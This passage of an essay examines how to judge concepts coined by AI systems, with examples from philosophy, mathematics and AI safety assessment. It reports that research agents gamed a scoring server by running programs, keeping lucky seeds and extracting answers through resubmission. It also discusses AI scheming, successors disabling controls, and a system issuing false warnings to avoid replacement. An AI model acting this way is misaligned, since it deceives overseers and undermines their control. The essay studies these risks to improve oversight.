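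As with a glossary, the system has to give its final definition before anyone picks the new blades. Someone other than the system should pick them, because a system that can predict where its concept fails could avoid those cases. The engineer also has to count the attempts. If the system proposes a new useless concept after every failure, and each one is tested on five new blades, there is a 47% chance that at least one of 20 concepts will pass.

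The questions shouldn't be too easy. If 95% of blades last 10,000 hours anyway, someone who always answers "it will last" has a 36% chance of getting all 20 questions right. The engineer could instead ask which of two similar blades will crack first, so that a guess has only a 50% chance of being right.

### Goodman's "grue"

Fresh tests make luck an unlikely explanation, but they can't distinguish between two concepts that agree on every case tested so far. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the invented word *grue*. Something is grue if it is green and people examine it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and they don't examine it before then.

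Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first claim predicts that emeralds nobody examines before 2030 are green, and the second predicts that they are blue.

Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the word suspicious, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words you start with. Let *bleen* cover blue things examined before 2030 and green things not examined by then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to use a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen".

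Goodman's own answer was that we should trust "green" because people have long used it to make predictions, a history he called *entrenchment*. A coined term has no such history, so entrenchment doesn't help much in judging it. But Goodman allowed new words to inherit some entrenchment from related old ones, so tying "dorvic" to familiar concepts would give the engineer a little more reason to trust it.

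The same problem could arise with blades. Suppose that "dorvic" really means "has small pores if cast before 2027, and otherwise has large ones". If the airline tests only blades cast before 2027, it can't tell this concept from "has small pores", however many it tests, but testing a few later blades could reveal the difference. The engineer should therefore list how the blades she cares about differ from those already tested, such as in alloy, age or repair history, and test as many of these differences as she can. She can't test them all, because next year's blades will always differ from this year's in some way that nobody has thought of.

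### Agreement with familiar concepts

"Grue" also matches a familiar concept, "green", on every emerald examined so far. Agreement is still worth checking, because a new concept that contradicts well-established results probably contains a mistake.

Physicists expect a new theory to agree with the old one where the old one is known to work. Einstein's formula for the kinetic energy of a moving object looks very different from Newton's, but at 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, their results differ by less than one part in 100 million. Near the speed of light they differ enormously. The agreement at low speeds explains why Newton's formula had worked so well, but physicists needed experiments with fast particles to find out that Einstein's was better.

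A system could also agree with the engineers just by imitating them, as the SmartVault's human simulator does. So the most useful cases are those where the system and the engineers disagree and someone can find out which is right, for instance by cutting the blade open.

### AI researchers that compete for a score

An experiment at Anthropic shows how hard it is to keep tests fresh when AI systems do the searching. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

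The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if the strong model did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. The agents couldn't see the correct answers to the test, but they could send their predictions to a separate server as often as they liked and get back a score.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

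The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher.
- On coding problems, where the task was to judge whether programs were correct, agents simply ran the programs. They also grouped the programs by which AI model had written them and checked which groups were more often correct.
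- Some agents trained a model many times with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Agents also extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

Keeping the luckiest result is another case of the selection problem. Limiting the number of submissions hardly helped unless the limit was extreme, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

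Anthropic detected these entries and disqualified them. The researchers then tried two of the best methods from the chat task on maths and coding. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

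They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tested at that scale.

A trick can still work on new test questions if they share the old questions' quirks. Each task already had a second set of test questions that were harder or came from a different source, and some of the tricks worked on those too. This resembles the problem with "grue", because a trick and a sound method can agree on every dataset built the same way. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets, as they did with the two methods.

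People can still understand the agents' ideas, though Wen and colleagues call a few of them "alien". One example, *overlap density*, scored 0.75. It trains the strong model on half of the examples, chosen mainly for how well the teacher's labels fit the way the strong model already groups them. The agents defined it step by step, and the researchers say checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have.

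They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to be understandable. Anthropic warns that models' ideas could become an "alien science" that is much harder for people to verify or contains errors they can't catch. It wants people to inspect the methods as well as the results. From the score alone, an agent that secretly runs the programs can look as good as one with a brilliant new method.

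### Repairing a definition or shielding it

When a concept fails a test, its author may change what the word means. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) shows how this happened in mathematics by retelling the history of one formula as an argument between a teacher and pupils.

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that for polyhedra, which are solid shapes with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6. In Augustin-Louis Cauchy's later proof, you imagine that the surface is rubber, remove one face and stretch the rest flat. You then divide it into triangles and remove them one at a time, checking that the total stays the same until only one triangle is left.

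The pupils find shapes that break the formula, and a pupil called Delta keeps redefining "polyhedron" or "polygon" to exclude them.

| Shape | Corners − edges + faces | Delta's new requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | A polyhedron is a surface rather than a solid |
| Two triangular pyramids that share an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Exactly two faces meet at every edge |
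| A spiky "urchin" with 12 star-shaped faces | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | The edges of a face must not cross |
| A picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Through any point, some plane cuts the shape in a single polygon |

Another pupil, Alpha, sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as any shape for which the formula gives 2. This would rule out counterexamples, but you would no longer learn anything from the formula, because you would have to do the count to find out whether a shape was a polyhedron. According to Lakatos's footnotes, real mathematicians made most of these moves, and one proposed something close to Alpha's definition in 1860.

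The teacher calls Delta's method *monster-barring*. Delta's definitions aren't absurd, and some textbooks still use one of them. But he chooses each definition only to remove the latest counterexample, and the next pupil finds another.

A better response is to ask which step of the proof fails. If you remove a face from the hollow cube or the picture frame, you can't stretch the rest flat. You can repair the theorem by restricting it to shapes that meet the condition this step depends on, which is that they stretch flat once a face is removed. Lakatos calls this *lemma-incorporation*. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) lists it as one of his three main strategies, along with monster-barring and *exception-barring*, which limits a claim to cases that seem safe.

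Mathematicians eventually found a formula that also covers the exceptions. A closed surface with *g* tunnels through it gives 2 − 2*g*, provided its faces have no holes. The picture frame has one tunnel, so it gives 0. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces that give 2 each, for a total of 4. The formula also predicts that a frame with two openings gives −2, which you can check by counting. None of Delta's definitions leads to a new prediction like this.

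An engineer can use the same distinction. Suppose a blade that the system called dorvic cracks after 3,000 hours, and the system then says it wasn't truly dorvic because its coating was too thin. She should check which other blades fail this new condition. If 12 blades still in service also fail it, and most of them soon crack, the system has probably repaired the concept. If the condition excludes only the blade that has already cracked, the system has only shielded the concept from a counterexample.

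Either way, the revised "dorvic" is a new concept, and it needs new tests because the system has fitted it to the old ones. The engineer should also track how many blades the claim still covers. A claim that once covered 400 blades and now covers 30 may be true but of little use to the airline.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

Finding no counterexamples is weaker evidence than it may seem. Mathematicians worked on the *Jacobian conjecture* from 1939 until 2026 without finding one. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn several numbers into the same number of new ones. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, you can reverse the map near every point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can then reverse it everywhere.

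The Jacobian conjecture had plenty of supporting evidence. Gao (2026) notes in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that it holds for polynomials of degree at most 2 in any number of variables, and of degree at most 100 in two variables. But on July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample of degree 7 in three variables, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable.

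The map turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three new numbers, the last of which is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*. It sends three different points to (−¼, 0, 0), so no map can reverse it everywhere. The table shows a check of the last number for each point.

| Point | 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, −¼) | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0 |

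The other two numbers take a few more lines, and a short calculation confirms that the determinant is −2 everywhere. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) date their check of the map in Isabelle, another proof checker, to July 20. They say that Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

Nobody needed to know how Fable found the map, because the counterexample uses only familiar terms and one counterexample refutes the conjecture. A reviewer of a new concept can therefore ask a second AI system to look for counterexamples. No one has to trust or understand that system, as long as people can check what it finds.

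### Digesting the counterexample

The check does not explain why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao points out that the map looks like a massive coincidence. Its three polynomials, each of degree 7 in three variables, have only 360 coefficients to adjust (120 each), but as many as 1,329 coefficients have to cancel for the determinant to be constant. Anyone trying possibilities at random would therefore have been very unlikely to find it.

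Two days after the announcement, Tao published an explanation that begins with multiplying polynomials. You can split the product (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes in the linear factor. So the map that takes a linear polynomial and a quadratic one to their product gives the same output for three different inputs. But a small change to the product moves its roots only slightly, so you can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. Once you fix how the two factors are scaled, you can therefore reverse the map near each of these inputs, but not everywhere.

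This map has five input variables, so Tao imposes two conditions to reduce them to three. The hard part is showing that three ordinary coordinates can describe the remaining inputs. There are essentially three ways to choose the second condition, and such coordinates exist for one of them. Tao confirms this by calculation but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation".

Working without AI, van Dobben de Bruyn proved exactly when the construction works in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (August 2026). The paper notes that many online explanations don't rule out the other cases, and some show only a single case that works. An explanation like that could have been fitted to the answer. An explanation that also predicts where the construction fails is easier to test.

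Another explanation used the term *tangent sweep*, which the mathematician David Speyer coined four days after the announcement. Two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it. If you describe locations by naming a tangent line and a distance along it, each of these points has two descriptions. The tangent sweep is the map from descriptions to locations, so it isn't reversible. Extra steps make its determinant constant.

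This concept does well on the outside tests. Gao shows that a simple choice of curve gives Alpöge's original map. The tangent sweep also accounts for an infinite family of counterexamples that Gallagher had found separately. Gao then extended the idea from curves to higher-dimensional surfaces and got new counterexamples with four and five variables, which he proved are not just three-variable examples rewritten with more variables. The concept leaves the two-variable case open, but someone who had never seen Speyer's picture could still check that the new maps work.

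### Measuring what a concept is worth

The tangent sweep is also useful because it replaces several examples with one idea. *The Second Machine Turn* (Asvin G., 2025) proposes a way to measure this kind of benefit, which it calls *compositional advantage*. The measure uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it.

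Let *Z* be a body of knowledge, such as all the proofs in a library, *W* a set of concepts, and *f* the rules for applying the concepts to *Z*. Asvin G. says that good concepts meet three conditions:

- *K*(*Z*) is large, so there is something complicated to explain.
- *K*(*Z*|*W*) is small, so *Z* becomes short to describe once you have the concepts.
- *K*(*f*) is small, so the concepts are easy to apply.

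The essay's main example is the concept of a "function", a rule that gives an output for every input. Astronomers and engineers used such rules for centuries before anyone named the idea. Naming it let people state results about all functions at once.

For an AI system that reorganises existing mathematics, Asvin G. suggests minimising *K*(*Z*|*W*) + λ*K*(*f*), where λ sets how much simplicity matters. As written, this formula doesn't penalise the size of *W*, so a "concept" that was just a copy of the whole library would make both terms tiny. A second formula, for systems that explore new mathematics, fixes this by adding a penalty for *K*(*W*).

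A harder problem to fix is that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every piece of data. Asvin G. concedes that even estimating it is difficult. Aksenov and colleagues consider a weaker kind of shortening that uses only definitions. Such a shortening is easy to check, but finding the best set of definitions still takes a lot of computation.

The measure also depends on the language you start with, as Goodman's example suggests. "Green" is shorter to define than "grue" in English, but not for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen". Changing the programming language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can exceed the benefit of a single concept. For oversight, it makes sense to measure length in the reviewer's vocabulary. Asvin G. expects people to prefer many concepts with simple rules, and AI systems to manage with fewer concepts and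 extremely complicated rules. A concept that suits the system may therefore not help the reviewer.

Simpler measures are easy to calculate but can give uninteresting statements high scores. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests rating a statement by the length of its proof compared with its own length, but acknowledges that every version of this has drawbacks. Fermat's Last Theorem would score very well, but so might a claim about the trillionth digit of π, which is short to state and may take a huge calculation to prove.

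In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested such measures on Lean's library Mathlib. In pairs of theorems where the library's authors had listed only one as a main result, the proof-length ratio ranked that theorem higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A combination of measures reached 78%, and adding a language model's opinion raised this to 81%. Knowing how often later proofs used a theorem didn't help. These results concern theorems rather than concepts, and they measure what mathematicians value, not whether a concept is reliable.

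There is some evidence that AI systems don't yet make full use of definitions and lemmas to shorten their proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) finds that AI-written Lean proofs have two to four times as much room for shortening as Mathlib's. The study counts only repeated material, so it would miss a lemma that makes a proof clearer without making it shorter.

An engineer can use a rough version of the shortening test. Suppose that half of 1,000 blades cracked early. Recording which ones did takes 1,000 bits, one yes-or-no answer per blade. If "dorvic" gives the right answer for 90% of them, she can record just the 100 exceptions, which takes about 470 bits. The concept is worth having if its definition takes fewer than the 530 bits it saves, about the length of one short sentence. A neural network that takes a million bits to describe would need to be applied to nearly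 two million blades, at the same accuracy, to save as many bits as its description uses.

The same accounting applies to the 20 correct predictions, which save 20 bits because nobody has to record those outcomes separately. But it takes about 20 bits to say which of a million concepts the system picked, so a perfect record on the blades it used to pick that concept saves almost nothing.

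## Safety assessments written in unfamiliar concepts

Suppose a developer asks its current AI system whether a more capable successor is safe to deploy. After a month of research, the system writes that the successor is *velic*, that velic systems do not act against their developers, and that the successor is therefore safe. This argument has the same form as the dorvic one, but the developer has fewer ways to check it. Nobody knows how to state "does not act against its developers" precisely enough for a proof checker, and waiting to see whether the prediction comes true is much more dangerous here.

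An airline can run a dorvic blade on a test rig until it breaks, and if one cracks early in service, the airline can ground the fleet and inspect the rest. The developer most needs to know what the successor would do if it could cause serious harm, but can't safely give it that chance to find out. A simulation is safer, but the successor may realise it is in one. If the first clear evidence of a mistake comes after deployment, the successor may already have disabled the controls people would use to stop it. Blades also tend to crack one at a time, whereas copies of an AI system may all fail in the same situation.

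### The argument from UK AISI

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at UK AISI (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of AI safety research. Each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next one isn't *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The researchers call this estimate an *overall safety assessment*. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors. The researchers argue that this plan could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system even if no agent ever sabotages the research.

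Some tasks lack clear criteria for success. People can easily mark some of these tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but human judgement on others is systematically flawed. Safety assessments depend on such judgements because researchers can't directly measure how a system would behave when the stakes are high. Instead, they measure things such as its answers to questions designed to test honesty, then decide how much they can infer about its safety from the results.

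Scientists often misjudge new concepts and later correct the mistake. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. That mistake did little harm, but a developer who wrongly believes that a powerful AI system is safe may not be able to correct the mistake later.

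The next premise is that most of the remaining errors will be ones reviewers miss, because developers train agents to produce work that reviewers approve. Suppose an agent's reports contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 50. If training then reduces each kind by the share that reviewers catch, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. Reviewers catch 9 of these, 82% fewer than before, but the number they miss falls only from 50 to 41.

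Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", and the model being evaluated can infer from the name that it is in a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake.

They then predict that assessments will drift towards concepts and structures unfamiliar to people. At first, people choose the questions and assemble the evidence. Later, agents invent new measures and research methods and write more of the assessments, while people review the results much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant. There is little evidence for this forecast yet. People could still follow even the oddest ideas from Anthropic's automated researchers. But the drift could be hard to notice if each assessment were only slightly stranger than the one before, as with the gradually widening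 limit on pore size.

People may be completely unable to evaluate an argument that a very capable AI system is safe. The argument might use concepts they have never learned, or rules of thumb that an AI system learned from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers would then have no way to identify its errors. A safety assessment in plain English can also mislead its readers, but unfamiliar concepts make the problem worse because readers can't notice when a claim sounds wrong.

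### Evidence that fails together

An assessment can mislead even if every paper behind it is sound and states its uncertainty correctly. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about one time in ten million. Suppose instead that all ten rely on the concept "velic", and there is a 5% chance that the concept is misleading in a way that makes them all wrong. Then the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%, about half a million times as high.

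Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example in which ten papers share one theory of how AI agents behave. In ordinary research, a reviewer may recognise the shared theory, but coined terms can hide it. If one paper relies on "velic" and another on "low torsion", a reviewer who understands neither term can't tell that they refer to almost the same thing.

### Training agents on work that people can mark

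Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents to make these judgements well. One is *generalisation*, in which developers train an agent on an easier task and hope that its skill carries over. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design an experiment that reveals whether a new model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn only to predict the results of flawed tests. Developers also can't measure whether the skill carried over if nobody can assess the new experiment.

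Some people expect that training models on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will also improve their performance on tasks that are hard to check. They can point out that models already write well, though good writing has no precise definition. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can reliably recognise good writing, so models have had useful feedback on it. They think developers need either a much better theory of generalisation or a better way to judge the hard-to-check tasks directly.

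The other approach is scalable oversight, which usually breaks a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a reviewer deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another model is scheming. Experts may disagree about this too. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is not known how often that is true in safety research. Someone also has to combine the answers, which are probabilities with shared sources of error, and existing methods such as debate and amplification don't do this well.

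One suggestion is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could read. The studies would be scored on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and fewer correlated results to combine. However, if the second agent already understands "velic", studies full of that word could score well and still be useless to a person who doesn't. The test would need some human readers, or at least a reader that had never encountered the term.

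They also suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge and other people can't. Such tests are suited to cases like the functor example, but not to concepts that have no experts.

### Judging the author instead of the argument

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He distinguishes between evaluating an output, such as a safety assessment, and evaluating the process that produced it. A developer who can't follow the velic argument could still study the system that wrote it, examining how often it has been right on questions that people could check, whether it becomes less reliable as questions get harder, and whether its internal computations show signs of deception. In practice, most evaluation mixes both approaches, much as we trust a doctor partly for the explanation and partly for the doctor's training.

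This matters most when reviewers can't evaluate the output even with help. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that AI assistance could enable ordinary crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory. But the workers could still find out whether a particular physicist had been right before.

A good record on checkable questions supports the velic argument only if the system is equally reliable on questions that nobody can check. The generalisation problem applies here too, because a system could, like the SmartVault's human simulator, be right in every case that people can check and wrong in the rest. Carlsmith thinks that studying behaviour can be extremely powerful if developers can rule out scheming, even when they can't see much of what happens inside the model. But they would need good evidence to do so, and a few successful tests aren't enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*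 (2026) says of the company's own tests that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Carlsmith also hopes that testable research will help with research that can't be tested. He distinguishes work that improves a measured score, ordinary science that makes testable predictions, and *conceptual research*, which people mostly have to judge by thinking about whether the argument is right. He expects people to be fairly good at judging automated work of the first two kinds. Developers could then use a lot of that work to improve debate, study how models generalise and learn to detect scheming before they rely on AI for conceptual research.

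Researchers could use this approach on "velic". They could train 100 small models, half of them to deceive their users in hidden ways, and ask the system which are velic. If its labels separated the two groups, the word would have some connection to safety. The researchers could also learn from the labels and try to sort new models themselves. They would still have to judge whether a pattern found in small models holds for a much more capable one.

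Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic, partly because they find that even work that looks testable depends on unclear judgements. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret the results. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, Carlsmith's testable research is less separate from conceptual research than it appears. His plan could still work, because other researchers can repeat an experiment with different choices. This often makes a mistaken choice easier to find than it would be in a purely philosophical argument.

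### Advancing in small steps

A developer could also make each new system only slightly more capable than the last. Bowkis and colleagues examine this plan, in which developers hope each generation can do the extra research needed to make the next one safe. Small steps might also help reviewers with unfamiliar concepts. If a successor uses two concepts that its predecessor lacks, the predecessor may be able to learn them, test them and explain them to people, but it would be much less likely to manage this with 2,000.

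A small gain in ability on benchmarks doesn't guarantee a small change in concepts. The steps between generations also have to be small enough for people to follow. After ten generations, the latest reviewer may understand its successor well while people understand neither. They would then depend on a chain of assessments. If each assessment has an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten steps is about 18%. Later steps may not correct it, because the dangerous system would help to write the next assessment.

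The developer can reduce this risk by pausing whenever people fall behind, but this could make progress very slow because engineers might need months to learn a single concept.

### Whether AI reviewers can replace experts

If people can't keep up, developers may want AI systems to do the reviewing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion.

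On these pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. Most models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although those two were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Even the 60% score may be partly luck. If all 19 models in the comparison had guessed independently, there would have been about an even chance that at least one scored that high. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. This suggests it has some real ability.

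Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Baig and colleagues told researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so a developer who relied on such a model as a reviewer could get a different verdict by reversing the order.

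People weren't very reliable either. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. They disagreed most often about how well techniques would work or what makes a proposal valuable, but in 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal. Misreadings would probably be more common if the proposals used coined terms.

The comparison also favoured people because the researchers had talked through their judgements and the models hadn't, as a reader pointed out in an online discussion of *TASTE*. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers did after a discussion. Another reader calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, which is very little time to form a considered opinion.

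Models do better on some related tasks. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning about questions that have little empirical evidence. The largest part of the index measures how closely a model's ratings of arguments match experts' ratings. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 overall, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and the best possible score is estimated at about 91. Leading models' scores have risen steadily since late 2024. But Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, so being good at judging arguments may not make a model good at judging which research is worth doing.

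One part of the index checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For instance, a model shouldn't think it more likely that A and B are both true than that A is true. A reviewer can use this check even when nobody understands the words involved. If a system gives a 70% chance that its successor is "velic" and an 80% chance that the successor is both velic and honest, its beliefs are inconsistent. Passing the check is much less informative than failing it, because consistent beliefs can still be false.

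AI reviewers may therefore be more useful for raising objections than for giving approval. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. While working, the agents had obtained AI reviews that raised many of the same problems, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. A person can investigate such objections even if the AI reviewer is often wrong.

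None of these studies tests unfamiliar concepts directly. The TASTE proposals describe ordinary experiments in ordinary language, and the task was to predict which ones experts would prefer, not to find a flaw in a safety argument. An AI reviewer that had learned a similar concept in training might do better than a person on "velic", but it might also share the author's mistakes.

### Refusing to act on ungrounded terms

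A developer could adopt a rule of acting on an argument only if someone outside the system that wrote it can ground its key terms. A term is key if the evidence would be too weak to act on without the claims that use it. To ground "velic", people would need a definition they understand, examples that teach them to sort new cases, or tests that connect the word to something they can observe. A copy of the system shouldn't count as an outsider, since it would probably share the system's errors.

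Under the rule, a developer could accept a computer-checked calculation full of coined terms, without anyone understanding every line, if its assumptions and conclusion used familiar terms. An argument can still be wrong after its terms are grounded. For example, people might learn exactly which systems are velic and then discover that velic systems are dangerous.

The rule's most obvious drawback is that it rejects some correct arguments. Suppose the arguments it rejects are right 95% of the time. If the only alternative is never to deploy the system, acting on them is worthwhile on average as long as the harm from a wrong one is less than 19 times the benefit from a right one. That level of reliability might justify replacing a cheap machine part on the system's advice, but it wouldn't justify deploying an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. Refusing also usually forfeits less than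 the full benefit, because the developer can deploy the system later if somebody grounds the term.

Delay can also be dangerous when other developers don't wait. Carlsmith worries that if AI greatly speeds up AI development while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labor, safety researchers won't have enough time. A careful developer that refuses unfamiliar arguments could fall behind a careless one that accepts them. The rule would put careful developers at much less of a disadvantage if all developers agreed to follow it or governments required it.

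The rule could also encourage a worse kind of argument. If developers reward only reports that avoid "velic", a system may learn to use "honest" or "safe" in the same unusual sense, as the blade system might with "sound". Reviewers should therefore apply the rule to familiar key terms too.

At present the rule would probably be a small burden, because the unusual terms people have decoded in models' reasoning have had plain equivalents. The burden would grow if safety assessments drifted toward unfamiliar concepts, as Bowkis and colleagues expect. A developer could reduce it by allowing limited uses of the new system that people can stop or reverse while they try to ground the term. But a more capable system might be dangerous even in limited use, so the developer would need reasons, stated in familiar concepts, to believe that the limits will hold.

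Warnings need a different rule. If the current system says its successor is "not velic" and therefore dangerous, the developer shouldn't ignore the warning just because nobody understands the word. Pausing for a month to investigate is much easier to reverse than deploying a dangerous system. A system could abuse this rule by issuing false warnings to keep its successor from replacing it, so the developer should record how many of its warnings turn out to be justified.
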